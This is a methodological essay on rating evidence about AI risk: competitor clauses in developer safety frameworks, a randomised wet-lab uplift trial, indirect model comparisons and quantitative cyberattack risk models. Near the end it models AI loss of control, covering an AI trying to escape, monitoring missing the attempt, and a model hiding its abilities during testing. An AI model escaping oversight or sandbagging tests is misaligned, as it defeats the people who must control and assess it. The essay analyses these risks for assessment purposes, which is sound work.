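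**Weakening one's own safeguards won't meaningfully raise the total risk.** For misuse, this holds only if attackers whom one model refuses to help know that a less guarded model exists and can easily switch to it. They must also gain nothing from using both models together, which Williams and colleagues think is unlikely because different models have different strengths.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on switching. Suppose 1,000 people want dangerous help. Of these, 600 first try a well-known model with safeguards and 400 go straight to a rival that never refuses. Then

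people helped = 1,000 − 600 × share blocked × share of those blocked who don't switch

If everyone who is refused goes to the rival, all 1,000 get help, and the well-known company's safeguards make no difference. If nobody switches, cutting the share it blocks from 95% to 60% raises the number of people helped from 430 to 640. If half switch, the number rises from 715 to 820. The companies' argument therefore holds only if nearly everyone switches. That level of switching is plausible for a determined group but much less so for someone acting on impulse.

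The argument is weaker still for accidents, because harm grows with the number of users. Williams and colleagues mention bad health advice and chatbots that worsen users' mental illness. Suppose a small company's chatbot has 10 million users and seriously harms 1 in 100,000 of them a year, or 100 people. A larger company's chatbot has 500 million users and harms 1 in a million, or 500 people. If the larger company lowered its safeguards to the small company's level, its chatbot would harm 5,000 people a year. The additional people harmed wouldn't otherwise have switched to the small company's chatbot and been harmed there, so that company's poor record doesn't justify lowering the safeguards.

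The same goes for loss of control over AI. Each dangerous model adds its own risk, as each careless virus laboratory does. Escaped models might also make one another more dangerous, for instance by exchanging code.

Even companies that made all these judgements correctly could erode safety standards, either gradually through risk creep or suddenly if one company abandoned its safeguards and the others followed to avoid losing business. Williams and colleagues also warn that a company that recognised a risk, guarded against it and then removed the protection would find it hard to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

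These objections come from reasoning about incentives, and Williams and colleagues don't describe a case in which a company used such a clause. They accept that marginal risk is generally sensible to measure, but object to using competitors as the comparator without much more analysis and public discussion. The companies' case seems strongest for deliberate misuse when the rival model is free, well known and easy to run. OpenAI's section 4.3 applies more broadly, including to self-improvement, where a second unguarded model could add a good deal of risk.

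### What became of the competitor clauses

In February 2025, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It dropped that clause, its broadest, in September 2025 but kept the narrower provision on security.

Anthropic's clause has changed more. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, trace it to 2023, when the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 the company widened the clause to cover any developer that passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced its strict requirements, which it could relax if rivals were careless, with more modest ones that it will strengthen if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead.

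Anthropic makes two main commitments about rivals, both of which apply only to models that reach its threshold for automating AI research. If it has clear evidence that no rival is close to building such a model, it will delay its own as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards. Neither commitment applies if even one rival has such a model and can't make the argument. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it doesn't promise to.

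Under the old clause, uncertainty about how good a rival's safeguards were was a reason to keep the strict requirements. Since the reversal, Anthropic needs strong evidence about its rivals before the stricter commitments apply, and the difficulties GovAI identified make that evidence hard to get.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later became more positive. They point out that Anthropic didn't weaken any existing safeguards and now explains its decisions in more detail. They also think admitting a constraint is better than leaving in place a promise the company would probably break. But they doubt that a report admitting unacceptable risk would cause as much alarm as an actual pause.

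OpenAI's clause is harder to follow. On 18 August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. By then it had evidence that its upcoming model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still used the existing framework to rate Astra as Critical, the first OpenAI model to get that rating. Four weeks later, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that OpenAI was still working on a framework for the safety documentation it wants before training continues. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes safeguards from training to release.

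It is unclear whether section 4.3 will remain after the rewrite, so citations should include its date, April 2025. The question matters more now that OpenAI has a Critical model. As written, the section would let the company consider reducing Astra's safeguards if a rival released a similar model without them.

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU Code. Its lowest tier for biological and similar weapons covers models with little advantage over public information or search engines. The next tier keeps the 2021 comparator for novices. The rules on accepting risk make no exception for when rivals are careless. If the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds an acceptable level, OpenAI won't release the model without further measures.

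The California law requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish under it, according to the extract in METR. OpenAI therefore has a legal duty to follow the document that contains the 2021 comparator, while the one that contains the competitor clause is voluntary. If OpenAI relied on section 4.3, it would still have to show that the remaining risk was acceptable under the Frontier Governance Framework. But that framework doesn't define "acceptable" with a number, so the company has considerable room to decide.

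## Running a trial against internet search alone

OpenAI's threshold for biology compares a model with the tools of 2021, but nobody can send trial participants back to 2021. Researchers instead give one group today's internet with the AI taken out. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory in the summer of 2025 and published it in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. As a PICO question, it asked:

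*Among adults with almost no laboratory experience, does adding the leading AI models of mid-2025 to the internet raise the share who complete three core laboratory tasks within eight weeks, compared with the internet without AI?*

The core tasks were culturing cells (keeping them alive and growing), assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they resemble the work of building a virus from scratch. The models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The trial therefore estimates how much the models could help someone who had got past those filters.

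### Taking the AI out of the internet

Search engines now show AI-written summaries above their results, so blocking chatbots alone doesn't remove AI from internet search. Active Site lent participants laptops and phones and used device and network firewalls to block every AI tool it knew of, including the search summaries.

The 76 people in the comparator group could use search engines, YouTube, Wikipedia, scientific papers and online textbooks. They could read forums such as Reddit but could not post or use email, chat or messaging, because a helpful stranger could have talked them through the tasks. The 77 people in the AI group had the same internet access under the same rules, plus the models.

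The groups worked in separate rooms. Participants could use the devices only during the 39 four-hour sessions and weren't supposed to study the tasks at home. Everyone took the same four-hour course on using AI before the random assignment, so both groups started with similar skills. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them, although the participants knew whether they had AI.

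In an exit survey, four people in the comparator group admitted using AI anyway, two of them once and two in up to a quarter of their sessions. Another 65 said they never had, and seven gave no answer. Excluding the four did not change any of the conclusions.

A rough calculation shows how much damage this could do. If people in the comparator group who use AI gain as much from it as the AI group does,

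measured effect = true effect × (1 − share of the comparator group using AI)

If the seven who didn't answer all used AI too, the share would be 11 out of 76, or about 14%, and a true effect of 10 percentage points would shrink to 8.6. People can lie in surveys, but a great many of them would have had to use AI to hide a large effect.

The ban on outside help probably matters more for interpreting the result. Most beginners can email somebody or ask a friend, and the models might add less for a person with a friend in a laboratory. The ban is fairly realistic for an attacker who works alone and keeps the plan secret.

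### What the trial found

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Risk difference, in points (95% interval) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
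| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |

The first row gives the result for the main outcome, which the researchers had chosen in advance. Only nine people completed all three core tasks, five with the internet alone and four with AI. With so few successes, one or two lucky participants could have reversed the order. If a GRADE panel decided that an increase of 5 points would be important, it would have to rate the evidence down for imprecision, because the interval includes that increase, no effect and a large decrease. It is fair to say that AI made no significant difference in this trial, but not to conclude from this result that AI doesn't help.

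Cell culture showed the clearest sign of uplift, and the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average, but the interval for the difference in success rates just includes zero. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. This result is weaker evidence because attendance depends on what happened after random assignment, so the people who kept coming may differ between the groups.

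Because successes were rare, the researchers also pooled all five of the trial's tasks, three core and two minor, in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability of at least some benefit. They planned this analysis only after seeing the results, so it deserves less trust than the main one. The upper limit of the interval may be the most useful result, because it means mid-2025 models are unlikely to have tripled novices' success at such tasks.

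The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would provide, because the same people took part throughout and anyone who got further at one step had a better chance at the next.

The Frontier Model Forum, to which all three developers belong, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. The forum had no authority over the design, and blinded judging and advance registration of the main outcome left little room for influence. The funding is still worth disclosing because a finding of little uplift suits the companies.

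### A wrong guess about the comparator group

The trial was too small because its planners overestimated how many people would succeed without AI. They expected 18.8% of the comparator group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. On those assumptions, about 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference. But only 6.6% of the comparator group succeeded, about a third of the expected rate.

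Their guess for cell culture was close (53%, against 55.3% in the trial), but they expected 58.5% of the comparator group to assemble the DNA and 42% to produce the virus. The actual figures were 18% and 12%.

The planners had expected AI to make success 2.15 times as likely. That would have raised a success rate of 6.6% to about 14%, and the trial would have needed roughly 270 people per group to detect the rise with the same confidence. The researchers calculate that, with the numbers it had, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

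Other experts guessed no better. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a survey of 77 forecasters taken before the results came out. The median forecast for the comparator group was 12%. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8%, while the virologists' median was 30%. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, but only 17 of them took part, so the gap could be partly chance.

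A wrong guess about the comparator also distorts any estimate of absolute risk. For the core tasks, the pooled model put the risk ratio at 1.32. Applied to different baseline risks, that ratio produces very different risk differences:

| Success without AI | Source of the figure | Added by AI at a ratio of 1.32 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | The trial | 2.1 points |
| 18.8% | The planners' assumption | 6.0 points |
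| 30% | The virologists' median forecast | 9.6 points |

Combining a reasonable ratio with the virologists' forecast would have overestimated the added risk more than fourfold. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, considers the measured success rate of novices without AI one of the trial's most informative results because experts had disagreed so much about it.

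*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common procedure. Five used the internet alone, and five also had OpenAI's o1. One person without AI and three with it finished on the first attempt. The paper reports that three of the five without AI had finished after a second attempt, but its account of the individual attempts adds up to two.

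The Los Alamos researchers concluded that the procedure was too easy to reveal uplift. But they had let experts help anyone who got stuck, so the comparator was the internet plus occasional help from experts, and they admit that the task may have looked easier than it was. With five people per group, the difference could also easily be due to chance.

They recommend a task that almost nobody in the comparator group can complete, so that there is plenty of room for improvement. The drawback, as Active Site found, is that the task can be so hard that almost nobody in the AI group completes it either. The best protection is probably to try the task on a good number of people without AI before setting the trial's size. Recording partial progress, as both teams did, also helps because many more people finish a step than finish the whole task.

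### Why a computer-based study found so much more

Zhang and colleagues used the same comparator for digital biology tasks. AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, and the AI group did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The main result, 4.16, is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer with and without AI. Chan and colleagues describe it as "4.16 times more accurate", but the ratio of the two accuracies is closer to 3.5.

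It was harder to keep the comparator group from using AI. Participants were supposed to use Google's "Web" tab to avoid its AI summaries, and the researchers could see only the AI use that went through their own platform. They argue that most people on the written tasks had little reason to cheat, because they were staff paid by the hour with no bonus for good answers. Secret AI use would have narrowed the measured gap, so it can't explain why the gap was so large.

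Another problem was that some of the questions came from public tests, and a few participants found them posted online in full. When this happens, participants in the internet-only group can look up the answers. Zhang and colleagues ended data collection early for one test and asked participants not to look up the answers to another.

Both studies used AI models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and both compared them with internet access without AI. The results probably differ mainly because the studies tested different kinds of work. In a written test, a novice can copy the model's answer. In a laboratory, the novice still has to carry out the advice by hand, and Active Site counted a success only if the same person completed all three core tasks.

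The internet may also be a stronger comparator for manual work. Both of Active Site's groups named YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because a video can show a technique. A strong comparator would also explain why Zhang and colleagues found no uplift on their virology design task, where everyone had the key paper.

Manual skill wasn't the only obstacle. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one stage of the DNA task, choosing the right materials and method, which people do entirely on a computer. The original paper had counted 56 people as requesting the correct materials. Many of them had also requested wrong ones, and the notebooks showed that only 29 people began their last attempt with a combination that could have worked.

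Twelve people in the AI group completed the task. That is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29, so beginners' lack of manual skill may have been less of an obstacle than it seemed from the original figures. Rodriguez and colleagues caution that those who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. They also found that the mid-2025 models often gave bad advice on that choice, and that models from 2026 no longer make the same mistakes. Repeating the trial with newer models could therefore show more uplift, even if they are no better at teaching manual skills.

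A GRADE reviewer should rate the two studies separately, since digital accuracy and laboratory success are different outcomes.

In 2024, tests using the same comparator had found no significant uplift, even on written tasks. One was OpenAI's test of GPT-4. Chan and colleagues also describe an exercise by the research organisation RAND, in which teams planned biological attacks with or without a language model, and the viability of their plans showed no statistically significant difference. Zhang and colleagues' tasks differed too much from these earlier ones to show how much of the change since 2024 came from better models.

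### An internet that no longer exists

Active Site needed firewalls because its comparator, the internet without AI, no longer exists outside a trial. Ordinary search engines often show AI-written answers that users didn't ask for, and chatbots are easy to reach. Such a trial therefore compares today's models with an earlier internet, which it can't reproduce exactly because a firewall that blocks chatbots doesn't block articles people wrote with them.

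The people who take part in these trials have changed as well. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. People who lost access to AI after about ten minutes of help did worse and gave up more often than people who had not been given it.

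If habitual AI users have the same trouble, a group without AI in 2026 is weaker than a similar group would have been in 2021. Suppose that 8% of novices would have completed a task in 2021, that 6% of today's novices can complete it without AI, and that 10% can complete it with AI. A trial would report an uplift of 4 percentage points, but the success rate with AI would be only 2 points higher than the 2021 rate.

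Nobody knows whether the effect is large enough to matter in a long trial. Liu and colleagues measured it on short tasks, and people may relearn how to work without AI over eight weeks. Active Site's comparator group was in a similar position, since its members took a course on AI and then lost access to it.

People willing to work without AI are also getting harder to find. METR (2026) reports that wider use of AI undermined its study of software developers. It had recruited 57 developers at $50 an hour and randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. According to *METR’s developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026), developers had come to rely on AI so much that they wouldn't work without it. METR judged the resulting bias severe enough to redesign the study.

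This kind of bias can hide most of an effect. If AI saves half of developers 40% of their time and the other half nothing, the average saving is 20%. But if most of the developers who benefit refuse to take part, the trial's estimate falls towards zero.

Novices in a laboratory seem less bothered by working without AI. Twelve people in Active Site's comparator group and 13 in its AI group dropped out or missed too many sessions, so there is no sign that people left because they had no AI. However, Active Site excluded anyone who refused random assignment, and people unwilling to go eight weeks without a chatbot may never have signed up.

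Some researchers have begun to leave out the group without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from late November, randomly assigned people to use either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same AI training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Nobody has to give up AI in such a trial, but it can't measure how much either model helps compared with internet search alone.

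### What the comparison can still tell us

Some decisions still call for a pre-AI comparator. OpenAI's threshold uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. An internet-only group is about as close as a trial can get to either baseline.

The internet without AI changes slowly, so this comparator also suits repeated trials. The co-author writing for METR proposes a new round about every six months, because four leading models came out during this trial and companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The proposal works only if companies can tighten safeguards after a release, so it doesn't suit models with published weights.

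The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, although the co-author expects later trials to go faster. Researchers who repeat it should recruit a new comparator group each time rather than reuse the 6.6% figure, because participants' habits and the web will have changed. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters in the survey by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of an AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat. They forecast this before Rodriguez and colleagues published their findings about the newer models.

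For a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights, a trial against internet search alone is indirect evidence, because people can already download other models. A reviewer with no better evidence should rate it down, probably by more than one level if the downloadable models are good.

A trial would serve more readers if it had three groups: one with the internet alone, one with the internet and the best model people can already download, and one with the internet and the new model. The co-author writing for METR says that adding another AI model is straightforward once the organiser has recruited participants, because most of the costs are fixed. Each group must still be large enough to compare the two models. If the company can afford only two groups, it should keep the two with AI and try to work out the comparison with the internet alone from other people's trials.

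## Estimating a comparison that no trial has made

Sometimes no trial has used the comparator relevant to a decision. A company may want to know how much risk its new model adds compared with an older one, when the only trials compared each model with the internet. A government may want to know how much AI increases cybercrime, which no trial can measure. Reviewers can still produce an estimate, but they must assume things that a trial would have tested, and under GRADE they lower the certainty rating because of those assumptions.

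### Comparing two models through the internet

A later trial might find that novices with a new model are 2.0 times as likely to complete a laboratory task as novices with the internet alone, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 3.3. For the models of mid-2025, Active Site's pooled estimate against the same comparator was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Dividing the first ratio by the second cancels the shared comparator. The result, 2.0 / 1.42 = 1.41, suggests that success is about 1.4 times as likely with the new model as with the old ones.

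To get an interval, statisticians take natural logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction:

log ratio (new vs old) = log ratio (new vs internet) − log ratio (old vs internet)

variance (new vs old) = variance (new vs internet) + variance (old vs internet)

The variance is the square of the standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to have moved a result. We add the variances even though we subtract the log ratios, because chance errors in two separate trials don't reliably cancel. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide on the log scale, so we can calculate the standard error from a published interval. For the new model, the standard error is (log 3.3 − log 1.2) / 3.92 = 0.258.

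| Comparison | Log ratio | Standard error | Variance | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model vs internet | 0.693 | 0.258 | 0.067 | 2.0 (1.2 to 3.3) |
| Old models vs internet | 0.351 | 0.323 | 0.104 | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |
| New model vs old models | 0.342 | 0.413 | 0.171 | 1.41 (0.63 to 3.2) |

Compared with the old models, the new model might triple the success rate or cut it by more than a third. If 8% of people succeed with the old models, the estimated success rate with the new one is 3.3 percentage points higher, with an interval from 3 points lower to 17 points higher. The last row of the table shows that the new model isn't necessarily more dangerous just because its effect was statistically significant and the old models' effect was not.

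Even if a bigger trial of the new model measured the 2.0 perfectly, the interval would still run from 0.75 to 2.65 because of the uncertainty about the old models. With groups of equal size and similar success rates, an indirect comparison needs about four times as many participants as a direct trial to be equally precise, since it has twice the variance and uses twice as many people. A developer that can still run the old model should therefore test the two models against each other. The indirect method is more useful when the developer has retired the old model.

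### When the internet has changed between trials

Comparing the AI users in each trial with that trial's internet-only group removes any difference between the trials that multiplies both groups' success rates equally. For example, the later trial might have recruited more capable people. If they are twice as likely to succeed with or without AI, both of that trial's groups do twice as well and its risk ratio stays the same. Directly comparing the people who used the new model with those who used the old ones would mix this difference in ability with the effect of the model.

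It can't remove a difference that affects only the comparator group. Suppose that 10% of people succeeded with the internet of 2025 and 14.2% with the old models, and that 20% succeed with the new model. The correct ratio of new to old is 20 / 14.2 = 1.41. The indirect estimate depends on what has happened to the internet-only group since 2025:

| Internet-only success in the later trial | New model vs internet | Indirect estimate, new vs old |
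|---|---|---|
| 10%, as before | 2.0 | 1.41 |
| 12.5%, because the web has more AI-written guides | 1.6 | 1.13 |
| 8%, because people are out of practice at working without AI | 2.5 | 1.76 |

(The middle row assumes that the guides don't help people who already have a model.) The confidence interval doesn't account for this kind of error, however many people take part. Reviewers can compare the internet-only success rates in the two trials, but the rates might differ only because the participants did, and they might match only because a better internet offset less capable participants. The only firm check is to include the old model in the new trial, which makes the indirect comparison unnecessary.

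An indirect comparison requires the trials to be alike in everything that could change the effect, which Schünemann and colleagues call the "similarity assumption". They think this assumption is always somewhat doubtful, so reviewers rate every indirect comparison down by one level, and by two if differences between the trials could plausibly explain or hide the result. They would rate down an analysis of 12 antidepressants by two levels, although it drew on 117 trials with more than 25,000 patients. Direct and indirect results in that analysis disagreed significantly in only three of 70 comparisons, but the tests for disagreement were probably weak and the article didn't report how similar the patients were.

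The evidence comparing the two AI models starts at high certainty because both trials were randomised. It drops to low certainty at best, losing one level for the indirect comparison and at least one more for imprecision, because the interval includes almost any threshold a panel might choose. If the internet has changed much between the trials, the rating falls to very low.

### Building a comparator from past attacks

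Nobody can randomly assign criminals to work with or without AI, but *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, published in December 2025 by the research organisation SaferAI, offers a way to calculate the comparison. The researchers describe an attack as a series of steps and estimate the yearly harm without AI from past rates, case studies and expert review. They then ask experts how each part of the calculation would change if attackers had an AI model of a given ability.

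Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In one, groups of about ten criminals break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal their data, encrypt their files and demand a ransom. The harm is

yearly harm = number of groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success

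| Input | Most likely value without AI | How the researchers estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 | Counts of ransomware criminals, narrowed to this type of attack |
| Attempts per group each year | 200 | Staff time needed, past attacks and the income a group needs |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | Nine steps with chances of 50% to 90%, multiplied together |
| Damage per successful attack | About $0.8 million | Average ransom plus the cost of recovery |

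Multiplying the four gives about $102 million a year, from 128 successful attacks.

Some of these inputs are uncertain. To estimate the number of groups, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 affiliates, the individuals and gangs who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by others. They assumed that 200 of these were groups of the right size, 80 of those attacked companies of this size, 32 of those both stole and encrypted data, and about 10 of those got in by exploiting a software flaw. They considered anywhere from 1 to 40 groups plausible.

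The number of attempts is a compromise between estimates of 150, 350 and 400. The 350 comes from dividing the number of successful attacks per criminal by an assumed success rate of about 10%. Using the 6.4% success rate from elsewhere in the researchers' calculation would give nearly 550, which is above their range.

They did check the total against outside data. Scaled up to all ransomware criminals, their figures imply about $600 million a year in ransoms, not far from a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. This supports the ransom figures, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the damage in the scenario. The rest is recovery costs, and the estimate of these may be too high because it comes from a survey that asked companies about their most serious attack.

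### Can a reviewer spot a bad estimate?

With so few data, the comparator depends heavily on the experts who review it. SaferAI tested one of these experts by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in the ransomware scenario and rewriting the reasons to match. The researchers warned the reviewer that some values might be false but did not say which ones.

| Step | Original estimate | False estimate | Reviewer's reaction |
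|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting the victim's data | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a serious obstacle |

The reviewer objected to all three false values in the right direction, and SaferAI concluded that the process works, at least for cybersecurity. The first two alone would have more than doubled the estimated harm, from $102 million to about $224 million.

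The test is still weak evidence. It involved one person, who knew to look for errors. The paper gives his comments only on the false values, so readers can't tell how often he objected to the genuine ones. Someone who called every estimate a little high would have caught two of the three false values. His suggestion of 60% might also show that the false 85% had influenced him. If SaferAI had accepted it in place of the original 50%, the estimated harm would have risen by a fifth. A reviewer can only compare an estimate with his own opinion, which may also be wrong.

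### Adding AI to the calculation

To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers describe a hypothetical model by the hardest task it can reliably do in a standard set of hacking tests. Experts then give a best guess and a range for each input, assuming attackers have that model, and revise their answers after discussing them with one another. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to do this for the ransomware scenario, and nine accepted. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts for all nine scenarios.

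A computer then drew a value for each input from the experts' ranges and multiplied the values together, repeating this 100,000 times. Using the simulated experts' answers, the most likely harm was $103 million a year with the best AI of October 2025, and 90% of the results fell between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion. With an AI that could do every task in the tests, the most likely harm was $196 million a year, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion.

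The 1% difference between the earlier $102 million and the $103 million isn't a valid estimate of AI's effect, because the two figures were calculated differently. The $102 million is a single multiplication of most likely values, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided spread of simulated results. These procedures can give different answers even from the same inputs. When Murray and colleagues compared figures calculated the same way, the human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, with a gap of more than tenfold in places.

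In two of the nine scenarios, the best AI of the time appeared to reduce the harm. This was partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead attackers or slow them down. In addition, the ranges without AI were wide and lopsided, while the simulated experts often gave narrower, more even ones, which lowers the average even if AI makes no difference. One of the human experts also seems to have overlooked the value without AI and gave a figure one-third as large. Having the same people estimate both sides of the comparison in the same way would avoid some of these problems.

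Errors in the comparator do less damage to a ratio than to an amount of money. Suppose AI raises the number of groups by 20%, attempts by 10%, the chance of success by 25% and damage by 5%. Then

1.2 × 1.1 × 1.25 × 1.05 = 1.73

so harm rises by 73%, or about $75 million on top of the $102 million. If there are really 40 groups without AI and not 10, the ratio is still 1.73 but AI adds $300 million. This works only if the experts' percentages would have been the same whatever starting value they saw.

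### Rating evidence from a calculation

*GRADE Guidelines 30* (Brozek, Canelo-Aybar and colleagues, 2021) gives guidance for this kind of evidence. It keeps the usual reasons for rating down, but reviewers have to consider both the calculation and its inputs. When the paper appeared, the GRADE working group was still developing detailed methods for each reason.

The ransomware estimate would start at low certainty because much of the data on past attacks is observational. Any one of three problems would then bring the rating down to very low. The survey of companies' worst attacks may be biased. The results are imprecise, since the top of the range for the best AI of 2025 is about 200 times the bottom. The evidence about AI is also indirect. For instance, the researchers use hacking puzzles to predict how ransom negotiations would go, and they admit that the fit is poor.

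Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can help with relative questions, such as which defences to improve first. That seems reasonable where the same error affects every option, though the lopsided ranges show that this isn't always the case.

### When the risk without AI is zero

Murray and colleagues also point out that their approach works poorly for attacks that don't happen yet, such as amateur hackers sabotaging a uranium plant. Without AI, the number of attempts is zero, and any percentage increase on zero is still zero, so the experts have to estimate the number of attempts with AI directly.

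For a permanent loss of human control over AI, the comparator's risk is zero by definition, so the added risk equals the total risk, *p*. The risk ratio is undefined because its denominator is zero, which rules out an indirect comparison of log ratios. The comparator adds no uncertainty, but there are no past cases from which to estimate *p*.

SaferAI's researchers believe their method would also suit loss of control because, like a cyberattack, it involves an actor, a series of steps and a measurable harm. However, they have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks. In an invented example, the yearly chance that an AI system tries to escape control is 10%, the chance that monitoring misses the attempt is 10%, and the chance that nobody can then stop it is 1%. Multiplying these gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.01% a year. If the true value of each figure could be three times as high, the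 true risk could be 27 times as high, or 0.27% a year.

Three such errors in the same direction would be unlikely if they were independent, but they may have a common cause. A model that hides its abilities during testing could make all three figures too low. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that allowing for hidden or undetected abilities would outweigh every other input in its calculations.

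Developers can measure some of the steps without a comparator. If an AI agent never escapes its test environment in 10,000 runs, the 95% upper limit on the escape rate is roughly 3 / 10,000, or 0.03% per run. At that limit, a developer with a million runs a year could see about 300 escapes. This estimate assumes that the agent behaves the same way outside the tests, and much more would have to go wrong before an escape led to a permanent loss of control.

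The zero applies only to a pre-AI comparator. With a post-AI comparator, a company has to estimate two uncertain risks and the difference between them.

A regulator who cares about the total can instead ask whether *p* is below a stated limit. If the limit is 1% a year, even the pessimistic 0.27% is below it, so reviewers might not rate down for imprecision. They would still have to rate the evidence very low certainty, because the inputs are guesses and nobody knows whether those three steps describe how people would lose control.

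## Choosing the outcomes and deciding which are critical

The company deciding whether to publish M has chosen its population, intervention and comparator. Its study will count how many biology graduates complete a harmless stand-in for virus production, but that count matters only for what it may show about attacks. A panel using GRADE therefore starts from the outcomes that matter to the decision, whether or not the study measures them.

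### The nine-point scale

The panel's members list every outcome that might matter to the people affected, good or bad. Each member then rates each outcome from 1 to 9 for its importance to the decision:

| Rating | Band | What the panel does with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 | Critical | Puts it in the evidence table and bases the recommendation mainly on it |
| 4 to 6 | Important but not critical | Puts it in the evidence table and gives it less weight |
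| 1 to 3 | Of limited importance | Leaves it out |

The panel chooses the outcomes and decides which are critical before anyone reviews the evidence. The list has to be short because, according to Schünemann in *GRADE Training*, panels typically can't balance more than five to seven outcomes.

CDC's *Chapter 5*, part of a handbook for the committee that advises the US government on vaccines, tells working groups to keep the five to seven highest-rated outcomes, including at least one undesirable effect. That rule prevents a list of only a vaccine's benefits. A panel on AI risk probably needs the opposite rule, that the list must include at least one benefit, because a list of only harms can only count against releasing a model.

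Average ratings can mislead. In one of Schünemann's examples, a panel on precancerous changes in the cervix gave resource use an average of 8.00 and mortality 6.53, so the averages alone would make resource use critical but not mortality. Members also disagreed considerably. Ten of the 19 who rated cervical cancer gave it a 9, and one gave it a 2. If half the members of an AI panel rate delays to vaccine research 9 and the other half rate them 3, the average is 6, and the outcome misses the critical band even though half the panel gave it the highest possible rating. CDC recommends reporting the range as well as the average and discussing any wide split before finalising the list.

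### Whose priorities count

The panel rates the outcomes, but Schünemann and colleagues want the ratings to reflect the priorities of the people the decision affects. In medicine, those people are usually patients. For M, they include the residents of any city an attacker might choose and people whose illnesses M might help researchers treat.

Experts can easily misjudge these priorities. NHMRC's *Forming the questions*, guidance from Australia's national medical research council, gives the example of people with arthritis, who may care more about reducing fatigue than reducing pain. Ideally, a panel reviews research on what the affected people value. Without that research, it has to rely on its members' experience, which is a good reason to include some members from outside the laboratory and the company.

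A company's own employees have a conflict of interest when they rate the outcomes. If they do it after seeing the test results, they can rate as critical whichever outcomes look reassuring. Anonymous ratings by outsiders, published before the tests begin, would prevent most of this.

### A list for model M

Suppose that a panel of residents, biologists and security officials considers whether the company should publish M's weights. The ratings below are invented, but the entries are ones that such a panel might plausibly suggest:

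| Entry on the panel's first list | What it stands for | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on a written virology test | Deaths from deliberate outbreaks | 9, taken from the deaths |
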